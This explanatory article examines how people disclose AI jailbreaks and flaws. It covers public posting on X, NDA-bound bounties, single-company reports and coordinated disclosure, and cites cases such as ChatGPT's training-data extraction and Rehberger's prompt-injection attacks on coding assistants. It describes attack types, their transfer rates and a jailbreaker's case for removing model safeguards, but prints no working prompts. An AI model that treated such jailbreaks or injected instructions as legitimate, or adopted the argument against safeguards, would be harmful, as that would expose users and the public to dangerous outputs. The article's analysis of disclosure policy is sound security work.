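# How findings about AI jailbreaks and flaws are shared: public posting, reports to one company, and secrecy

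## What is a jailbreak, and who can be told about one?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that it gives answers they were meant to prevent. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers, the companies that make and run these models, train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on building a bomb. Many developers also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones.

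People outside AI companies regularly find jailbreaks, and not all of them mean well. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. Both authors have tried to get developers to act on jailbreak findings, so they have a stake in the issue. A finder who means no harm still has to decide whom to tell, how much and when. Security researchers call this disclosure, and they were debating it long before there were chatbots to jailbreak.

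### Universal, narrow and transferable

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. One that circulated soon after ChatGPT's launch got the model to answer questions about hacking, weapons and sexual content. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only a specific behavior and may work for only one prompt.

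Different scales rate the jailbreaks between these two differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a draft scale in 2026 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. One of its four axes is breadth, the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the same technique works. A jailbreak that worked on every kind of hacking request and nothing else would score high on that axis. It would fall in the middle of the scale that CNAS proposes, which runs from one prompt, to many prompts in one domain, to many across several domains. Calling a jailbreak "universal" is therefore not very informative without naming the domain.

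Whether a jailbreak is universal doesn't determine how many models it works on. A universal jailbreak may work only on the model it was found in, while a very narrow one may work on a dozen models. A flaw found in one developer's model that also affects other developers' models is a transferable flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that introduces a tool for reporting AI flaws, calls this a "universal flaw", so "universal" means something different there than it does in "universal jailbreak". Transfer matters here because the person who finds such a flaw has information that several competing companies need.

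"Flaw" is the broadest term. Longpre and colleagues define it as any set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a policy, written or implied, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist without an attacker, as when a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine. A chatbot that a skilled user can talk into helping with a weapon also has a flaw. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Security professionals call conditions that may lead to an incident a "vulnerability", and safety engineers call them a "hazard". The paper gives both words the same definition.

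### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Jailbreaks don't fit the pattern of ordinary software bugs well. An ordinary bug usually sits in identifiable lines of code, so a programmer can reproduce it, rewrite those lines and ship a new version.

A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), a report from the file-storage company Dropbox, describes an input that made GPT-4 reproduce a passage it had memorized in training, but not every time. A company that tries a reported jailbreak once and sees a refusal has therefore learned little about whether it works, and the reporter cannot always demonstrate it on demand.

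Repair is also harder. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a 2023 post by researchers who had made ChatGPT leak text from its training data, distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a weakness in the system, from an exploit, which is one particular attack on it. Blocking the exploit can be easy, since a filter can reject prompts that resemble the one in the report. The weakness remains, however, and a very different prompt may reach it. CNAS explains that this should be expected of machine learning generally, because a model learns from examples which requests to refuse and no model generalizes perfectly from its examples, so some harmful requests will always get through.

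People disagree about how discouraging this should be. Google says it doesn't run disclosure programs for jailbreaks partly because fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The test results that CNAS collects partly support each side. By January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defenses without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These were different companies' models, so the results don't show a change over time. Still, defenses evidently can get much better, and a developer's claim to have "fixed" a jailbreak is best understood as a matter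 of degree. Strong defenses can also block legitimate use, which ordinary patches seldom do. Anthropic tuned the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block some harmless requests so that they would catch harmful ones more reliably.

Companies also differ on what counts as a security problem. Anthropic does not include cases where a user gets Claude to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and it publishes its own system prompts. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs altogether, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Even companies that accept that a jailbreak matters have no common way of rating its severity, as Anthropic acknowledges in presenting its draft method. That draft measures a jailbreak against what attackers can already do without it, so its severity can fall over time, which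 is unfamiliar in software security. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious hole in widely used software, would have been serious when the hole became public in December 2021. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### What a finder can do

In software security, a coordinator is a third party that takes reports of flaws and passes them to every affected company. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Its guide *Disclosure Choices* arranges the options for handling a flaw by how much the public learns, from nothing to everything. For AI models, it also helps to ask which companies find out. The finder's options are then to publish, tell one developer, tell several affected parties or a coordinator, or keep quiet.

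| The finder... | Attackers | The model's developer | Other affected developers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| publishes at once | get the method while it still works | hears when everyone does | hear when everyone does, if they are watching | learns the full problem |
| tells one developer | learn nothing from the finder | gets the details and time to work | learn nothing unless the first developer passes it on | learns nothing unless the developer agrees or a deadline passes |
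| tells several parties or a coordinator, then publishes | learn nothing until publication | gets the details and limited time | get the same | learns after the waiting period |
| stays silent | learn nothing from the finder, but may find it themselves | learns nothing | learn nothing | learns nothing |

Publishing a flaw at once lets users learn what is wrong with a product they depend on and demand a repair, and it lets other researchers check the claim. But attackers read the same post. CERT/CC describes a middle course, limited disclosure, in which the finder announces the problem but withholds the technical details. This suits jailbreaks fairly well, because the public has an interest in knowing that a model helped with a weapon but not in knowing the wording that got it to help. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the finder's claim without being able to check it.

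Telling only one developer about a jailbreak keeps the method away from attackers and gives the developer a chance to fix the flaw. What happens next depends on that developer. If the flaw also affects competitors' models, the competitors keep running those models without knowing they are vulnerable.

Some people who find a flaw keep quiet because they hope attackers will never discover it. Others are bound by a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal specified information. Others are afraid to report what they find. In an order called *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, the US federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned government departments that researchers who find flaws in their systems "may fear legal reprisal" and that some may not report at all.

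The ChatGPT leak suggests that it is unwise to count on nobody else noticing a flaw. In April 2023, Dropbox's engineers came across odd behavior in OpenAI's models and took it for ordinary nonsense output. In July, an academic and industry team working on something else stumbled on what appears to have been the same weakness. CERT/CC cautions that data on the results of keeping flaws secret are hard to find, because those flaws stay hidden.

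### How software security arrived at coordinated disclosure

CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since its founding in 1988. Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post a vulnerability, began in 1993. According to a recollection passed on in flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, a security professional's blog post, its purpose was to do in the open what CERT was doing badly. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* recounts how, over the same decade, hackers turned the open publication of vulnerabilities, which they called full disclosure, into an accepted research practice and themselves into employable professionals. Supporters of full disclosure did not trust software companies to fix vulnerabilities unless customers knew about them, while opponents thought it gave criminals the means to attack.

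In October 2000, CERT/CC moved closer to the position of those who favored publishing flaws. Hernan (2000) announced its new policy on Bugtraq in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. CERT/CC would make every vulnerability public 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allowed an earlier or later date in special circumstances, such as attacks already under way. The center would tell the companies its plans, negotiate other dates where necessary and credit the finder. It would still not publish code for exploiting the flaws.

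In a statement quoted by Route Fifty (2000), CERT argued that without responsible disclosure, people who discover vulnerabilities often feel they have no choice but to go public to force the company to act. A guaranteed publication date removes that motive. It also stops a company from stalling forever, which a private report alone does not. The limited period of silence before publication is called an embargo. Telling the affected companies privately, allowing a limited time for a fix, and then publishing is called coordinated disclosure. Older texts call this "responsible disclosure", but Microsoft later pressed for the more neutral name.

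ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) suggested that CERT's 45-day policy might end a heated fight that had gone on in the security community for more than a decade. Paller, a critic of the policy, told Government Technology that attackers do not need 45 days, so staying silent about an unrepaired flaw for that long helps them. He also granted that CERT could hardly have satisfied both sides. He was right on both counts, because the embargo is a compromise in which each side accepts some risk. It has lasted nonetheless, and in July 2026 the NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, joined CISA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands in issuing guidance on how organizations should set up a coordinated disclosure program.

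### A case that went well

The ChatGPT leak is the standard example of the bargain working for an AI model. On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, sometimes behaved very strangely. By July 31 his team had established that it was emitting long stretches of text from a public dataset of the kind used to train language models. The full study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), was a serious embarrassment for a product with a hundred million weekly users. The team extracted several megabytes of training data for about two hundred dollars and estimated that they could extract around a gigabyte by spending more. The output included the email address and phone number of a real person or firm. In the strongest configuration, more than five percent of the model's output was copied word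 for word from the training data, in runs of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The team sent OpenAI a draft on August 30, discussed the details with the company, waited 90 days and published on November 28. They also sent early drafts themselves to the makers of GPT-Neo, Falcon, RedPajama, Mistral and LLaMA, the public models in the study. When 404 Media tried the attack after publication, ChatGPT refused the request. In the paper, the team thanks OpenAI for helping to mitigate the vulnerability.

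The repair had gaps, however. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a reporter still getting suspicious output from the copy of GPT-3.5 that Microsoft hosted on its own cloud, though he could not confirm that it was training data. Breitenbach and Wood then found that OpenAI's filter missed a variant of the attack, which also extracted memorized text from GPT-4. Dropbox reported this on January 24, 2024. OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication, but it had blocked the variant by January 29 and let Dropbox publish early, in March. As the first team had described, blocking an exploit did not fix the underlying vulnerability, and the second private report helped close some of that gap.

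This case was easier than most for two reasons. The finders included researchers at Google DeepMind, whom a rival company is unlikely to ignore. The leaked material was also text, some of it personal, which is harmful but does not help anyone build a weapon, so the companies and the researchers had less to disagree about when it was time to publish.

### The picture in March 2025

Some of the same researchers were among more than 30 who proposed a new scheme for reporting AI flaws in March 2025. Wired covered the proposal, and MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* reproduces part of the article. "Right now it's a little bit of the Wild West," Shayne Longpre, an MIT doctoral candidate and the proposal's lead author, told the magazine. He described three problems. Some jailbreakers post their methods on X, which puts models and users at risk. Others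 tell only one company about a jailbreak that may affect many companies. And some flaws stay secret because the people who found them fear being banned or prosecuted for breaking a company's terms of use.

These are three of the four rows in the table above. The fourth is coordinated disclosure to everyone affected, which software security had arrived at by 2000. Longpre had no doubt about why people stay silent: "It is clear that there are chilling effects and uncertainty," he said. A chilling effect occurs when people don't do or publish research because they fear the consequences. But Longpre was also arguing for a remedy, and the excerpt doesn't include a count of flaws that were posted publicly, reported to only one company or kept secret.

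In 2026, Longpre and colleagues shifted the emphasis from his earlier work, naming three basic problems with AI flaw reporting: researchers cannot find the right channel, the channels do not fit together, and the finder has to tell every affected company. By this account, people post jailbreaks on social media partly because they do not know where else to send them, an explanation that is more forgiving than recklessness and easier to act on. Fear of punishment is not on the list. It comes up only near the end of the paper, where they call safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research, "essential". But the paper is a study of reporting forms, and such a study would be unlikely to find people too frightened to fill one in.

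## Why do some researchers post jailbreaks in public?

Longpre and colleagues think people post jailbreaks partly because they don't know where else to send them. That is true of only some posters. The best-known jailbreaker on X knew about a paid reporting program and refused to take part, and one of the most productive finders of flaws in AI products reports everything privately before publishing it. Different motives call for different responses. A better reporting form may help someone who couldn't find the old one, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the safeguards shouldn't exist.

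### How many jailbreaks people post

The most careful count of publicly shared jailbreaks is now dated. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on the chat service Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, shared by 803 accounts. Most of those accounts (632) shared only one jailbreak, but 28 kept refining their prompts for over 100 days. Until August 2023, most of the sharing took place on Reddit and Discord. From September, prompt-sharing websites supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes one such site, JailbreakChat, where users voted prompts up if they worked and down if they failed, so the most popular ones rose to the top of the page.

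Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 count, so the amount of posting in 2026 is unknown. Newer figures measure other things. In the preprint *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues gathered 198 flaws from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. They filtered heavily to get a set worth testing, so the drop from 1,405 doesn't mean that people post less. The dataset in *SoK* (2025) contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts taken from 48 research sources, so it isn't a count of forum posts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) covers 2.2 million conversations with chatbots, most of which contain no jailbreak.

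### Nowhere to send it, or no wish to sign

For many companies the missing channel is real. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 of them, or 36 percent, gave outsiders no way to report a flaw, and that only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Jailbreaks were in scope in 27 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and so turns the model against its own user. (The 27 percent can't be a share of all 264 companies, since that would come to more than the 48 that mention AI flaws. It must describe a smaller group.)

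A company may not answer reports even if it has an address for them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI through the company's email address for problems with its models. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and he got only an automated reply. Shen and colleagues told five organizations, including OpenAI, about their findings. By the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the Vicuna model, had acknowledged the message. These cases are good evidence that reporting channels fail, but weaker evidence that the failures cause researchers to post jailbreaks in public. Barton-Cooper, for one, left the method out when he wrote about the episode.

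Other researchers find a reporting channel and object to its terms. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but only if the finder signs an NDA covering the findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think jailbreakers must therefore choose between keeping their work secret indefinitely and posting it on X, and they say many choose X. They quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask."

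The clearest case is the jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. According to *Jailbreaking AGI*, a Latent Space podcast interview, he sat out a $30,000 challenge from Anthropic. He and his collaborator John V help run BT6, a group of 28 hackers that only wants work if it can make the data public, and they have also turned down jobs from companies. People who give up money over a principle probably hold it sincerely. But the demand for open data was only part of Pliny's quarrel with Anthropic. He also complained that the challenge had a buggy interface and faulty automated judging, and that the criteria for success kept changing.

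### Credit, and two kinds of right to know

About four hours after OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, Pliny had posted a prompt on X that got it to write explicit lyrics and try to diagnose patients from X-rays. He told VentureBeat in *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) that he intensely disliked being told he couldn't do something, and that each new jailbreak felt like "a personal victory" over the companies' resources. Being first also brings more recognition when the jailbreak is public, since a private report reaches only one company. That recognition may lead to paid work. Pliny was doing contract work at the time, including some red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but he didn't say whether his posts had brought him the work. Reputation explains less about the 632 accounts that shared one jailbreak each, which look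 more like people passing on a trick.

Pliny also gave a political reason. He wanted people to see what current AI can do and conclude that filters are largely futile, and he thought removing the "chains" would be better for transparency and freedom of information. On this view, users have a right to the unrestricted model, posting the prompt gives them access to it, and a fix would be a setback. He did call his work a public service that helps the companies, so his position isn't entirely consistent, but it is hard to see what reporting channel would satisfy him.

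The other, more modest version of the right to know holds that people who rely on a product should be told when it is unsafe. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, takes this view. He wants his readers to see through marketing claims and to ask vendors basic questions, such as whether a product can be made secure at all. Users can do this without knowing how to carry out an attack, so this view supports disclosing that a flaw exists more strongly than it supports publishing instructions for exploiting it.

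### Rehberger and the slow companies

Rehberger spent much of 2025 attacking AI products, mostly coding assistants that can read files and run commands. He announced the results on his blog, Embrace the Red, in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), and published almost daily through August. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 entries, on products including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer. In some cases he got the product to leak a user's chat history or passwords, and in others to run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. Two of the flaws have numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

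Johann Rehberger reported every flaw in his series, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), to the company first. By his account, many companies fixed theirs quickly, some within days. Others ignored him for months, a few stopped answering altogether, and some flaws were still open when he began publishing. According to the series' site, he wanted to expose unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action." Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called the series a "fantastic and horrifying" demonstration of how common these weaknesses are.

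His case is a strong argument for a deadline but a weaker one for posting jailbreaks, because nearly everything he published was prompt injection. Prompt injection harms the person using the product, who can read the post and then switch the product off or stop connecting it to private files. A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon harms strangers, who can't protect themselves by reading a warning.

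Pressure is also less effective when a company doesn't know how to fix the problem. Rehberger thought some vendors were unsure how to deal with prompt injection. In April 2026, he found another way to get Claude to give up personal data, according to Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026).

Researchers sometimes publish out of anger rather than strategy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as an example of what happens when companies make legal threats or break promises. They list retaliation, attention and forcing a quick fix as the reasons people publish when private reporting breaks down, and one post can serve all three.

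The threat of publication may matter even when nobody carries it out. In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, the security writer Schneier (2025) repeats his 2007 argument that private reporting became possible only because full disclosure was the norm, and that it remains a good idea only while full disclosure is the threat. He was endorsing a talk by Kendra Albert, who argued that some bug bounty programs now remove that threat by making researchers promise to stay silent. If Schneier is right, researchers who post in public help those who report privately, since companies answer private reports partly because they fear public ones.

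Nicholas Carlini's experience suggests that researchers don't always need to publish a flaw to get it fixed. Carlini, one of the researchers behind the ChatGPT data leak, recalls in *Why I attack* that he found about a hundred flaws in websites in the early 2010s. He reported them, the developers fixed them, and he rarely published them. A website runs on its owner's servers, so users have nothing to install once the owner repairs it. A chatbot is similar in this respect, but private reporting works only if the owner fixes the flaw.

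### What publication does for defenders and attackers

Publishing a jailbreak puts pressure on the developer and lets outsiders check the claim. It also gives researchers test material, a benefit that is less common in software security. *SoK* collected jailbreak prompts in a dataset so that researchers could study and compare attacks and defenses. *JailbreaksOverTime* uses old jailbreaks from a public site to study whether detectors keep up as attacks change. Defenders need examples of jailbreaks to build a classifier that recognizes them, and they can get these from public posts without asking anyone's permission.

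A public post also warns other developers, though the warning is useful only to the extent that their models share the flaw. Gasmi and colleagues found limited transfer between the nine models they tested, which suggests that competitors would learn little from many posted jailbreaks.

Attackers can often use a posted jailbreak more easily than an ordinary software exploit, which may take skill to adapt. VentureBeat noted that users could copy and paste Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak until OpenAI blocked it. Posted jailbreaks can also keep working for a long time. Shen and colleagues identified five that succeeded 95 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. Publicity hadn't led to a quick fix in that case, possibly because OpenAI hadn't noticed the posts or couldn't fix the problem.

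### The economics of software disclosure

Economists have tried to measure these effects for ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that public disclosure of a vulnerability made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, replotted the team's data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. A simple plot can mislead because the flaws that people publish may differ in severity from the ones they report quietly, but a statistical model can also mislead if it adjusts for such differences badly.

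Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on secret vulnerabilities, published ones without a patch, and published ones with a patch. On average, the patched ones attracted the most attacks. When a company patched a vulnerability that the public hadn't known about, attacks spiked and then declined, probably because the patch shows attackers where the flaw is before many customers have installed it. When a company patched a vulnerability that was already public, attacks fell. Attacks on secret vulnerabilities rose slowly until publication and dropped quickly afterwards.

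Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found clearer harm from full disclosure. Compared with limited disclosure, it made the first attack more likely, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The total number of attacks didn't change. Attackers mostly attacked earlier, especially in busy periods, when defenders had many other vulnerabilities to deal with.

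The spike in attacks after a patch should be much smaller for a chatbot than for ordinary software, because the developer updates the model for everybody at once and attackers have no patch to study. That favors private reporting, since the fix reveals little to attackers. It doesn't hold for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't update copies on other people's computers. Causing attacks to happen sooner is also worse for a jailbreak than for an ordinary bug if the developer would have fixed it within weeks, because only attacks made before the fix succeed.

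In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe raised broader doubts about the benefits of publishing research. Publishing a software vulnerability often helps defenders more than attackers, because a company that learns of the bug can usually fix it. They argued that nobody should assume the same of AI research, since some misuse exploits people and institutions, which are much harder to fix than programs. In their account, the balance depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether a good defense can be found.

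Their argument fits jailbreaks only in part. A jailbreak is closer to a software bug than most AI research is, because an identifiable developer can respond to it. Attackers also find many jailbreaks without help. But a jailbreak is unusually easy for an attacker to use and unusually hard for a defender to eliminate. Their worry applies most strongly to jailbreaks that unlock the most dangerous information. Little is lost if a model writes explicit lyrics for a few days before the developer blocks the prompt, but if it explains how to make a chemical weapon, anyone who saved the answer still has it after the block.

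### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with made-up numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a jailbreak works on one company's model, and each attacker who can use it for one day causes one unit of harm, called an attacker-day.

If the finder publishes at once, 200 attackers pick up the method and the embarrassed company fixes it in 5 days, which makes 200 × 5 = 1,000 attacker-days. If the finder reports privately, the company takes 60 days. There is a 25 percent chance that attackers discover the method themselves in that time, on average halfway through, and 40 of them then use it for the remaining 30 days. Private reporting therefore causes less expected harm, at 0.25 × 40 × 30 = 300 attacker-days.

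Changing one assumption at a time gives the following.

| What changes | Publish at once | Report privately |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 300 |
| Forty attackers already have the method on the first day | 1,000 | 40 × 60 = 2,400 |
| The company takes a year over the private report | 1,000 | 0.25 × 40 × 182.5 = 1,825 |
| A rival's model has the same flaw, and stays open 100 days longer because nobody told the rival | 1,000 | 300 + 0.25 × 40 × 100 = 1,300 |
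| Publicity doesn't speed up the fix, which takes 60 days either way | 200 × 60 = 12,000 | 300 |

Three of the four changes reverse the answer. With the other numbers fixed, private reporting stays ahead until the company takes more than 200 days. The real threshold is lower, because a longer wait also gives attackers more time to find the method. People who favor publishing tend to picture companies that ignore reports and attackers who already know the jailbreaks, while people who oppose it tend to picture attackers who learn mainly from public posts and fixes that take the same time whether or not a jailbreak is published. Each view is accurate for some jailbreaks.

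Attacker-days are the wrong measure for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because the number of attackers who learn the method matters more than how long it works. Suppose one attacker in a thousand could turn a forbidden answer into a working weapon, and needs the method for only an hour. If 200 attackers see the published method, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one of them could do this. With private reporting, the chance is about 1 percent, or 4 percent if 40 attackers are certain to find the method themselves. A faster fix barely changes these figures, because the harm comes within the first day. So the usual argument for publishing, that it forces a quick repair, is much weaker for these jailbreaks.

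### Publishing the result without the recipe

Barton-Cooper's account of the SpaceXAI report is an example of limited disclosure, the middle course that CERT/CC describes. He says what the model produced but not how he got it to do so. The public learns that a safeguard failed and that the company didn't answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like this to become normal, with researchers free to discuss their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed.

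The finder and the developer may then disagree about how serious the flaw is. Gleave, whose organization tests models for several developers, says that labs often contest the severity of his team's findings. Outsiders who can't see the prompt can't tell who is right. Such disputes can matter a great deal, since an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to cut off access to the model within days of its launch.

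Withholding the exact prompt may not be enough, because a competent reader can use an explanation of the technique to write new prompts. Shen and colleagues found that by November 2023, OpenAI's updates had pushed the success rate of about 71 percent of the jailbreaks they collected below 10 percent. But when they altered a tenth of the words in the most effective jailbreak, its success rate rose from 48 to 86 percent. So even after a company announces that it has blocked a reported prompt, the method may still be unsafe to publish.

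Some methods may be too dangerous to publish at any date, particularly if they unlock help with weapons and no developer knows how to stop them. But withholding a method denies other defenders the chance to prepare, unless the finder tells them directly. It also offers less protection when the ingredients are already public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Keeping one more combination secret does very little to protect those two models. If testers have attacked a model for more than a thousand hours without finding a universal jailbreak, publishing one would give attackers something they would struggle to find themselves. The case for withholding a method therefore gets stronger as defenses improve.

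## Why does a report usually reach only one company?

Someone who finds a jailbreak and decides not to post it publicly still has to choose which companies to tell. One report is enough if the jailbreak works only on the model where it was found. But if it works on several companies' models, an attacker blocked by one company can use it on another's.

### How often jailbreaks transfer

Researchers usually measure whether jailbreaks transfer between models by collecting prompts that beat one model and sending the same prompts to others. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed, word for word, 40 attacks that had drawn answers with the highest possible harm score from an open model made by OpenAI. Against Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 28 of the 40 (70 percent) drew an answer that scored at least 4 on a harm scale from 0 to 5, including 9 that drew a 5. Two Claude models were more resistant. On average,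 16.2 percent of the attacks drew a score of at least 4 from them, and 6.2 percent drew a 5.

*JailBound* (2026) reports success rates between those extremes for attacks developed on a small Chinese open model: 20.8 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5 percent on GPT-4.1 and 36.2 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Low rates still leave models exposed, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works. At 16.2 percent, six or seven of the 40 replayed attacks worked on the average Claude model.

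Attacks that beat a well-defended model also carry over to other models more often than attacks that beat a weaker one. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injection, not jailbreaks, on AI agents that use websites. Attacks that hijacked GPT-5, the best-defended model tested, also hijacked the other models 82.5 percent of the time on average. For attacks that hijacked DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the figure was only 39.1 percent. If jailbreaks behave the same way, other companies most need to hear about flaws in the best-defended models. Some of those models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose paid programs require an NDA.

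*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that how well a jailbreak transfers from one model to another depends on how strong it is against the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so a finder who wants to know which companies to warn has to try the jailbreak on each product. That takes time and may get the finder banned.

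Some attacks hardly transfer between models. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle payments, tested every attack on 14 models. Of 2,809 attacks at the middle levels of the test, 83 got at least one model to send money it should not have. Of those 83, 43 worked on one model, 28 worked on two, and none worked on more than five. Tricking a model into moving money is a different task from getting forbidden information out of it, and the paper limits its conclusion to this one setting. Still, a finder who assumed that every flaw is shared would send many unnecessary warnings.

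Gleave's nonprofit, FAR.AI, found a similar unevenness in its tests of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks in SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and about $278 on Gemini. Because the search found none on the other two models, the cost there is above $14,200.

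Some jailbreaks reported by outsiders have also worked on many products at once. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two of them. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, according to CyberMaterial's *AI vulnerabilities found in major platforms*, and the other affected all of those except Meta's. Each was of low severity by itself. The center coordinated the reports and the affected companies acknowledged them, as happens with ordinary software.

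### Every company has its own form

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), a finder whose vulnerability affects several AI services should submit a separate report to each of them. Anthropic adds that it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other services. So it doesn't stand in the finder's way, at least under this policy, but it doesn't offer to pass the report on either. (The NDAs of the paid programs are less clear about telling a second company.)

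Longpre and colleagues examined 12 of the most prominent reporting systems, recording what each one accepts, how much it requires of the reporter, and what its operators can do with a report. They reviewed the forms between July 2025 and January 2026. In the summer of 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and CERT/CC.

Four of the 12 systems belong to developers (two to OpenAI, one each to Anthropic and Google) and take reports only about that developer's products. The other eight cover any company's systems. They are CERT/CC, CISA, three public databases of AI flaws and incidents, a bounty platform run by Mozilla, an OECD reporting framework that the public can't yet file to, and ATLAS, a project of the research organization MITRE that collects attacks on AI.

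Of the 12 systems, only 3 allow anonymous reports, 9 offer some path to public disclosure, and 8 coordinate with other organizations. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields. The eight that coordinate include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's security program. Longpre and colleagues counted a system as coordinating if its operators had a process for sharing reports, whether or not they used it. But they found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

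The forms also ask for different things, so a finder can't just paste the same report into each one. Suppose someone has a jailbreak that works on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and wants to report it through each developer's main form and to CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. The required fields add up as follows.

| Form | Required fields | Does it take jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (vulnerability form) | 5 | No, Anthropic wants them at a separate email address |
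| Google (AI vulnerability program) | 8–9 | No |
| OpenAI (security program on Bugcrowd) | 4 | Doubtful, since it is meant for security vulnerabilities |
| CERT/CC | 13 | Yes, it has published notes on several |
| CISA | 18–20 | Doubtful, since it is meant for security incidents |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | Probably, since it covers attacks on any company's AI |
| **Total** | **63–66** | |

After filling in the forms, the finder would have sent at least two of the reports to the wrong place, because neither Anthropic's form nor Google's accepts jailbreaks. Those two forms account for 13 or 14 of the fields. The finder would then have to write to Anthropic's other address and look for another way to reach Google.

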